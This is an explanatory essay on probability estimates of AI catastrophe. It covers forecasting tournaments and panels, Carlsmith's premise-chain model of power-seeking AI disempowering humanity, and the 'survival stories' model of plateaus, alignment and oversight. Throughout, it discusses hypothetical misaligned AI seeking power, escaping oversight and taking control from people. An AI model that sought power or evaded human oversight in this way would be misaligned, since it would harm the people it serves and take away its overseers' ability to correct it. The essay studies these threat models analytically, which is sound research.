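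In theory, when two groups can't communicate and each earns money by predicting the other's forecasts, their best strategy is to work out which forecast good evidence supports, because the other group is trying to do the same. This fails if both groups can more easily settle on another number, such as a well-known published estimate. People who predict the other group well also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds for questions about 2100.

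### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants forecast the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. They had to write out their reasons, and the institute paid bonuses to people whose reasons persuaded others and who predicted other participants' forecasts well.

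The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the institute merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's summary of its arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The institute consistently reports a total of 169 participants, but the split between superforecasters and experts is less certain. Its summaries of the AI results list 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Those numbers may be swapped, since 88 superforecasters seem to have answered the question about an AI catastrophe. Either way, there were far fewer AI experts, because the expert group also included specialists in other dangers. The counts also depend on when they were taken, since 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out.

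The overall figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 3% and 12% that Luckbox reported come from the same forecasting project.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
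| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The AI experts' probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Their probability of a global catastrophe from AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, was nearly six times as high. So the two groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe at all. Going by the medians, superforecasters expected roughly one AI catastrophe in six to end in extinction, and AI experts expected one in four.

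Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, almost double their figure for AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. When the institute asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The tournament had no question about disempowerment, probably because deaths are easier to define and count, so the 0.38% leaves out part of what P(doom) usually covers.

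Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for the whole group. The scoring method partly builds in this result, so it doesn't show that the lowest estimates are the best. Most people assume that others think somewhat as they do. When the group's median is below 1%, someone who puts the risk at 20% will tend to guess too high, and someone who puts it at 0.3% will guess about right. The second person scores better even if the first is right about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it.

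### Why four months of argument changed so little

The institute had hoped that the two groups would learn from each other, and people could earn money for persuading others. Few changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and the gap between 0.38% and 3% remained at the end.

Karger and colleagues write that the participants' continued disagreement would be puzzling if they had been weighing evidence as ideal reasoners do. Two people who respect each other's judgement should treat a large disagreement as a sign that one of them has missed something, and both should revise their forecasts. The disagreement is less puzzling if people look mainly for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them. Participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but ordinary ones for the next few years,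 which fits that explanation. The pattern also fits the simpler explanation that these participants think the danger will arrive with superintelligence, and that superintelligence is decades away.

Participants' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggest that the format was also to blame. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question and then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another kept wanting to set up calls because the arguments were too complicated for comment threads. A participating superforecaster thought that discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. They also thought the organisers had spread people over too many questions when a few mattered most, such as how suddenly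 AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

That superforecaster also said that many of the others suspected the recent progress in AI was more hype, because AI had disappointed people for decades. One of them could not see how an AI could ever understand causality, but became more open to the idea after reading Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect.

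The experts had their own biases. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The reading material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others saw the 10% in a well-known book as the pessimistic view and didn't want to look even more extreme. If so, the published estimates led some participants to give lower numbers, as well as leading others to give higher ones.

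Forecasts were also highly correlated across topics, with people who gave high estimates for AI tending to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Knowledge of machine learning can't explain a high estimate for nuclear war, so part of the disagreement probably came from different views of how fragile the world is in general, which would be hard to change with arguments about AI.

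### Mathematics gold at 2.3%

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. AI progressed much faster than either group had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
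| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given the July 2025 olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had, so by Bayes' rule it favours the experts' view of AI progress by nearly 4 to 1. Together, the four results favour that view by more than 4 to 1, but by much less than the 65 or so to 1 that comes from multiplying their ratios. Multiplying is valid only if the results are independent, and they are not, because faster AI progress in general would raise scores on all of these tests.

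Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts had been more wrong about green technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts had been too optimistic about technology in general, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

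Individual participants in both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but did not beat the crude rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, and crude rules do well on those. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. Forecasters can't use either rule for existential risk from AI, because assuming that nothing changes gives a risk of zero and there is no trend in extinctions to extend.

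The olympiad error shows that the superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI progress, and their views on speed are one reason they put the risk at only 0.38%. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was only 13%. The same survey allows a rough correction for this error. In it, they put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, a little lower than in the tournament itself, and at 1% if AGI or AI with a comparable economic effect arrives by 2070. If they had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would have been more than four times as high, but still only a third of the AI experts' figure.

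So most of the remaining gap is about what happens after AGI arrives, and no benchmark result is direct evidence about that. The correction may still be too small, because people who imagined AGI arriving around 2060 would have assumed decades of preparation, which would be impossible if it arrived around 2030.

For every risk the institute examined, the correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their long-range estimates was close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose long-range estimates to trust, as the institute had hoped it would. This is less surprising because the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. If two people make the same predictions for 2024, the events of 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then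 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

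A good record does not always go with a low estimate, either. Samotsvety, a forecasting team known for its success in competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, assuming no catastrophe before sufficiently advanced AI exists. That figure came from 13 people, and a takeover need not kill anyone, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.38%. Comments published with Samotsvety (2024), a set of forecasts of smaller disasters, show one member's working. This person gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and gave AI a 70% chance of causing a million deaths if it did and 20% if it didn't. Together these come to

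0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

or a 40% chance of a million deaths from AI within a decade, counting wars fought with it. Another comment describes swinging between 0.2% and 20%. Skill at questions that resolve in a year or two evidently leaves room for a hundredfold range in one person's head.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same kinds of people repeatedly over three years. The results could show whether events change people's views where arguments did not. LEAP draws its experts from a wider range of fields than the tournament did. *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 people working at policy think tanks. Another 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions.

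Events seem to have changed the superforecasters' views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same people rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between them. In the spring survey, superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 50% chance that, if so, this agreement would come by 2047. That implies about a 40% chance by 2047, compared with the 13% by 2070 that superforecasters gave in 2022. The definitions of AGI differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large change.

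In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030, using the tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the probability at 2% after slow progress, 10% after rapid progress, and 5% with no scenario specified.

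These estimates are conditional. Few of the experts regard rapid progress by 2030 as certain, so quoting the 10% alone would overstate their overall estimate of the risk. AI may still be an assistant in 2030 because it was harder to build than people thought, rather than because governments delayed it, so the fivefold difference doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so the 2% includes the risk from superintelligence that arrives later, for example in 2045, after slow progress this decade.

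Experts also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median was 15% in the rapid scenario. The institute divided each expert's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Some of the disagreement about these shares was over which catastrophes count as caused by AI. For example, a war in which both sides used AI to choose targets could be counted either way. Respondents who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

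The 5% from LEAP's experts is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, but the difference could easily come from who was asked. More than half of LEAP's experts are economists and policy researchers, and the tournament's AI experts belonged to a group with many ties to effective altruism. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The groups ranked differently on smaller disasters. Superforecasters put the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Since superforecasters were the most pessimistic here, general optimism alone can't explain the low probabilities of extinction they gave in 2022.

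In a wave before Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported LEAP panellists' forecasts about scenarios. It asked them to predict what share of the panel would say that the slow, moderate or rapid scenario best fitted AI progress in 2030, then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. But a panellist who is sure that progress will be moderate, and expects 20% of colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 20% for the rapid scenario despite thinking its probability is close to zero. Readers pointed out the error, and commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank it for revising both the post and the full report.

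The wording of the options is also a problem. The slowest option already describes a capable assistant, so anyone who expected less had to choose it anyway, and people may treat the middle option as the moderate view because it is in the middle. Neither problem undermines Wave 9's 2% and 10%, which are conditional on a scenario, however likely it is. But because of these problems, nobody should combine those figures with the original report's probabilities to calculate an overall risk.

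### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked AI systems for forecasts since September 2026. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that updates weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the sources it relied on most. In the survey of 241 models, each model answered without doing research first.

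AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with at most one model from each family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The published figure is the median of the four answers, which is the average of the middle two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported a 12.3% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100, more than double the LEAP experts' 5%, and a 19% chance of one from any cause.

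The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the median can move noticeably when one model's estimate changes or the institute replaces a model. The median was 6% at launch and below 5% when Harford quoted it in an October column. For AIRO, each model also forecasts how capable the best AI will be in six months, then estimates the risks if progress is faster or slower. The models' estimates for 2030 were 1.42 times as high when they assumed progress at the high end of their forecasts.

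The main argument for trusting these forecasts is the models' accuracy on other questions. In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that the best human forecasters were still more accurate than individual AI forecasters. In July, a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that nobody has measured how quickly that success fades on less traditional ones. Extinction by 2100 is far from a traditional question, and the superforecasters' own record with AI shows that skill on traditional questions may not carry over.

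Like the 241 models in the earlier survey, these four are not independent, and they can find LEAP's results online before they answer. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, four models' forecasts would count as only 1.6 independent forecasts.

AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms may prove more useful than its figures for 2100, because some of them can be scored within a few years. The models also estimate the chances of cyberattacks, epidemics and incidents involving misaligned AI at several levels of severity, such as 100,000 deaths or the equivalent in illness or economic damage. If these estimates are badly wrong for incidents that kill a thousand people, there will be little reason to trust the models' estimates for ones that kill a billion.

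## Estimates calculated from a chain of premises

Survey respondents and forecasters usually give one number for the whole catastrophe, which makes it hard to see where two of them disagree. Some researchers instead split the catastrophe into steps that must all happen, estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps the calculation is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

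This formula holds whether or not the steps influence one another, as long as each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps. To estimate C, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which A and B have come true, and that world may be very different from today's.

### Six premises and a product of 5%

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the outcome.

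His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
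| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
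| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. He assigned 80% to premise 2 because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for so many tasks. The other 20% covers a future in which collections of specialised systems do the work without anything that plans in the relevant sense. Premise 2 requires strong incentives to build systems with all three APS properties, so critics who have quoted the 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents have misstated it.

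Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building safe systems with the difficulty of building dangerous ones that people would still want to deploy. Even if safe systems are hard to build, someone will deploy a dangerous one only if it looks safe or profitable enough, and Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems.

Premise 4 is that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith's estimate is as high as 65% because it assumes the earlier premises are true, so people have strong reasons to build such systems and the dangerous ones are easier to make. He thought the less responsible developers would then go ahead, and others would feel pressure to follow. He left 35% for the chance that smaller accidents would prompt an adequate response first, that limits on what the systems can do would prevent the damage,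 or that people would avoid such a costly mistake, given their strong incentives to do so.

He saw a very big difference between causing damage on that scale and disempowering everyone, so he put premise 5 at only 40%. He had not thought much about premise 6.

Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, so the 5% is not his estimate of the total existential risk from AI. He also called the figures unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from roughly 1% to 40%.

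In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, but increases of no more than ten percentage points in each of the first five premises would be enough to double the estimate. If those premises rise to 75%, 90%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and the rest stay unchanged, the product is 10.2%.

### Other people's figures for the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of the reviews, by philosophers, AI researchers and others. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall probability at 0.00002%, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel at 0.4%, and the forecaster Eli Lifland at 30%, 1.5 million times Thorstad's figure.

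Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later recruited 21 superforecasters to do the same. They first worked alone, and then the company put the questions on a shared platform where they and other superforecasters could challenge each other. It took the median of everyone's latest answers in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Lifland | Superforecasters (May 2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
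| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Total they gave | About 5% | 30% | 1% |

Lifland gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for premises 1 and 6, and at most double Carlsmith's for the others. His total is still six times as high because moderate differences in the same direction compound when the probabilities are multiplied.

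The superforecasters' probabilities for premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their probabilities for premises 4 to 6 multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought the conditions for deploying dangerous systems might well arise, but that even then humanity would almost certainly keep control. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, too, superforecasters and AI experts seemed to disagree mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

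Part of the difference comes from premise 6, that a future that AI systems took from humans by force would be a terrible one. Whether that is true depends on ethics and on what those systems would do with the future, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to superforecasters on it. Replacing their 40% for this premise with his 95% raises the product of their probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%.

He lowered his confidence somewhat after seeing their results. But he found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive, and he wasn't sure how far a record on short-range questions carries over to questions like these.

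The total they gave, 1%, is five times the product of their medians. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the medians of separate answers don't have to multiply to the median of the totals. In the first round, the median total was lower than the product of the medians, at 0.3% compared with 0.9%.

Two individual answers are harder to explain. One superforecaster gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.007% but put the overall probability at 5%, about 700 times higher. Another gave probabilities that multiply to 0.4% but put the overall probability at 15%. They may have misread the question, or they may have done the multiplication and not believed the result.

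The same group also answered two simpler questions. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would destroy humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. Either the longer horizon or the smaller number of steps could explain the whole difference from 1%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, argues that calculations like Carlsmith's are biased towards low answers. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a reasonable-sounding probability, and multiplies these to get a tiny number that mostly reflects the number of stages.

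Suppose a forecaster tends to write 70% for anything she thinks fairly likely. If she splits an event into three stages and multiplies their probabilities, she gets 34%. With six stages she gets 12%, and with twelve she gets 1.4%. The number of stages shouldn't change the answer, because the probability of each stage should rise as the stages get smaller. A stage with a probability of 49%, for example, could be split into two stages of 70% each. People who don't raise their figures enough when they split the stages will end up with a total probability that is too low.

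Near-certain stages cause the same problem. If ten stages each deserve 99%, their product is about 90%, but a forecaster who gives each one 90%, because going higher feels arrogant, gets 35%. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* observed that giving a factor 100% should be no more controversial than leaving it out. Otherwise anyone could lower an estimate by adding conditions that are almost sure to hold, such as that the universe doesn't collapse first.

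Correlation between the steps in a chain can distort an estimate more than the number of steps does. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster independently has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the probability that all three happen is 36.5%, because each step that happens is strong evidence that AI is hard to control. A forecaster should therefore give the first step 50%, the second 82% assuming the first has happened, and the third 89% assuming both have.

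Garfinkel suspected that something like this had happened to him. His 0.4% surprised him, because he would have guessed a couple of per cent. He thought the number of stages might have biased his answer downwards even if a catastrophe does require all of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, said his real view was more pessimistic than his six estimates implied, partly because of the fallacy.

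Carlsmith accepted in the original report that these biases are possible, but replied that the alternatives have biases too. A person who estimates the probability of the whole catastrophe at once may overlook how many things it requires, and some events do require many things. A flaw in one method also doesn't show that another is better.

As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He also rewrote both versions so that the premises described humanity staying safe, and got a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. As he admitted, these results are weak evidence against the bias, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. A better test would give the six-premise version to half of a new group of forecasters and the three-premise version to the rest.

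The fallacy explains some low totals much better than others. The superforecasters' product would still be only 0.5% if they had given 100% to premises 1 to 3. It is low mainly because they put disempowerment at 5% even after a trillion dollars of damage, so anyone who disagrees has to dispute that figure directly. The fallacy is a more convincing explanation for a total like Garfinkel's, which Garfinkel himself found too low.

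### Counting the ways to fail

Lifland and Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the argument's direction as well as its length. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for humanity to lose power, but they thought it might be more natural to ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely.

The answer can reverse depending on whether the chain lists the conditions for disaster or for safety. If disaster requires five things and each has an 80% chance, the probability of disaster is 33%. If safety requires five such things, the probability of disaster is 67%. A forecaster who habitually writes 80% will therefore sound moderately optimistic in the first exercise and gloomy in the second. Choosing between them requires an argument about whether disaster or safety actually depends on more uncertain conditions.

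Listing separate routes to disaster also raises the total estimate. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide events that kill all or nearly all humans into five pathways. In four of them, a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intends the killing, while in the fifth nobody does. They point out that humanity has to prevent all five to survive.

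If there are *n* independent routes and each has probability *p*, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the total risk is 23%. With ten routes, it is 40%. This method has its own version of the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who assigns at least 1% to every route, however far-fetched, will reach a total of at least 18% after listing twenty.

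Correlation makes it more likely that every step in a chain happens, but it makes it less likely that at least one of several routes leads to catastrophe, because the disasters overlap in the same possible futures. If the five 5% routes were independent, the total risk would be about 23%, but if they all depended on the same unknown fact, so that either all of them happened or none did, it would be 5%.

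### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reverse Carlsmith's method in *AI Survival Stories*, which first appeared in Philosophy of AI in 2025. They list the main ways humanity could survive and multiply the probabilities that each one fails. They think this shifts the burden of proof, because stories of survival, once written down, may be just as speculative as sceptics say stories of destruction are.

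Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard. In a cultural plateau, it never does because humanity bans the research needed. In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In oversight, some systems have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them. The paper compares these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, where a disaster happens only if it can pass through all four.

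Each story faces a different difficulty. Rapid progress and heavy investment make a technical plateau less likely, and a ban requires competitors worldwide to agree. Powerful systems may have goals that conflict with human ones, and no method of oversight is perfectly reliable.

In the paper, destruction includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include AI systems governing humanity while leaving individuals largely free. The paper's estimates cover a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's run only to 2070, so the totals are not directly comparable.

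The figures below show how five imaginary people would fill in the model. Each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if all the stories to its left have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
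| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance. In a preprint of the paper, this person's probability of destruction is between 24% and 81%, but four layers that each fail 75% of the time give 32%, while five would give 24%.

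They conclude that reasonable disagreements about individual stories lead to enormous disagreements about the total risk, which the table supports. They also conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and give an example to show how hard it is to stay below that. If someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity, extremely powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving. To keep the total under 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work.

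The 5% figure is less secure than this suggests. The moderate optimist's 50% is only an illustration, and raising it to 53% for every story brings the risk below 5%, while 60% brings it to 2.6%. The result depends on whether the difficulties the paper raises are serious enough to keep the probability of each story near 50%.

### The critics of the survival stories

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc, a researcher at Arb Research, argues that the case against the alignment story shows at most that AI systems may want things that conflict with human aims. He points out that states also have conflicting aims and often compete without destroying each other. In their reply to Svarc and the journal's other commentators, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that states deter one another because their power is comparable, which may not be true of humans and superintelligence. They add that one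 of the arguments Svarc attacks, about AI systems seeking power, only needs to lower the probability of alignment by a few percentage points.

If the strong optimist lowers the probability of all four stories from 90% to 85%, the probability of destruction rises only from 0.01% to 0.05%. To reach 5%, the optimist would have to lower each story's probability by about 37 percentage points. Cappelen and colleagues have other arguments against alignment, but those would have to justify most of that reduction.

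Other critics accept the method but doubt that the list is complete. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) describes a future with many superhuman systems, most of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives in this future, but hardly through oversight, since humans may no longer control any of the systems.

Dung concludes from this that Carlsmith's kind of calculation gives a lower bound on the risk, because it may leave out some routes to destruction, and that the survival stories give an upper bound, because they may leave out some routes to survival. Dung recommends using both methods. If the lower bound comes out above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

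This holds only if the probabilities in each calculation are right. Carlsmith's later figure, the lower bound, is above 10% by 2070, while the moderate optimist's, the upper bound, is 6.25% over thousands of years. The lower bound is above the upper one, but this shows only that Carlsmith and the moderate optimist disagree. Dung's test would be more useful if one person made both calculations for the same event and period.

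Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their total is in principle an upper bound, but doubted that it was much too high. They were happy to add a fifth story about competing AI systems. They compared the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. A list of the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party, won't be complete, but it would be odd if the real reason weren't on it. This comparison favors their list, because most people know from experience why friends miss parties, and no one has similar experience of how a species might survive superintelligence.

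Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows that the obvious repair, adding a story called "anything else", doesn't work well because the total then depends on how someone divides up possibilities that nobody has thought of. If the catch-all gets a 50% chance of success, the moderate optimist's total halves from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories and each gets 50%, the total falls to 0.39%, which is eight times lower than with a single catch-all.

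Grossi also thinks the moderate optimist has made the conditioning error. The best way to oversee powerful AI will probably involve other AI, which works only if the overseers are aligned, so those methods are unavailable once alignment has failed. If they made up half of the chance of successful oversight, its probability falls from 50% to 25%, and the total rises to 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. If a third of the original 50% instead depended on aligned AI and another third on a research ban that has also failed, only about 17% would be left, and the total would be 10.4%. The paper's formula already uses the right conditional probabilities, so his complaint applies to anyone who fills it in with 50% because they have no idea.

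A failed attempt at one layer can also weaken another. In one of Grossi's examples, an AI accident frightens the public and research loses its funding, but a powerful system eventually emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. Overseers would then have to oversee it with outdated tools. A ban that nearly worked could therefore leave humanity worse off at the next layer than no ban at all. A model with one fixed number per layer would not include this effect.

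The model also assumes that one successful layer is enough to protect humanity. The philosopher Vredenburgh argues that this overlooks dangers that build up gradually. Finance, energy and defence might come to depend on many modest AI systems until a small shock makes them all collapse, much as a financial crisis spreads between banks. Humanity would then be in danger even if AI had stopped improving years earlier. Cappelen and colleagues replied that such systems would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so by their definition no technical plateau would have occurred. This keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau less likely, so a reader who gave a plateau a 50% chance because AI might stop improving should now lower that estimate.

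### What a single product hides

Both methods usually put one number on each step, although the people supplying the numbers are often very unsure of them. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a prize competition on AI forecasts, Bates replaced the single figures in Carlsmith's model with ranges. He reported a best estimate of 1.6% and concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

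Multiplying the average probability of each step can hide how much the risk might vary. Suppose each of six steps has a true probability of either 20% or 80%, with both equally likely and the steps independent of each other. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%, which is the correct average risk in this case. But the true risk could be as low as 0.006%, if all six probabilities are low, or as high as 26%, if all six are high. It is below 1.6% in about two-thirds of the combinations, and a few high-risk combinations pull the average up.

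If the uncertainties are correlated, the product of the averages is wrong as well as uninformative. Evidence that AI is hard to control should raise the probabilities of several premises at once. High values then occur together more often, which raises the average risk. Carlsmith noted that his random draws of values for the premises missed some correlations of this kind.

Bates warned that "means are misleading" in such cases. His 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by multiplying the odds together and taking a root, which gives very low values much more influence than an ordinary mean does. Readers objected that the ordinary mean of his results, 9.7%, should have been the headline figure.

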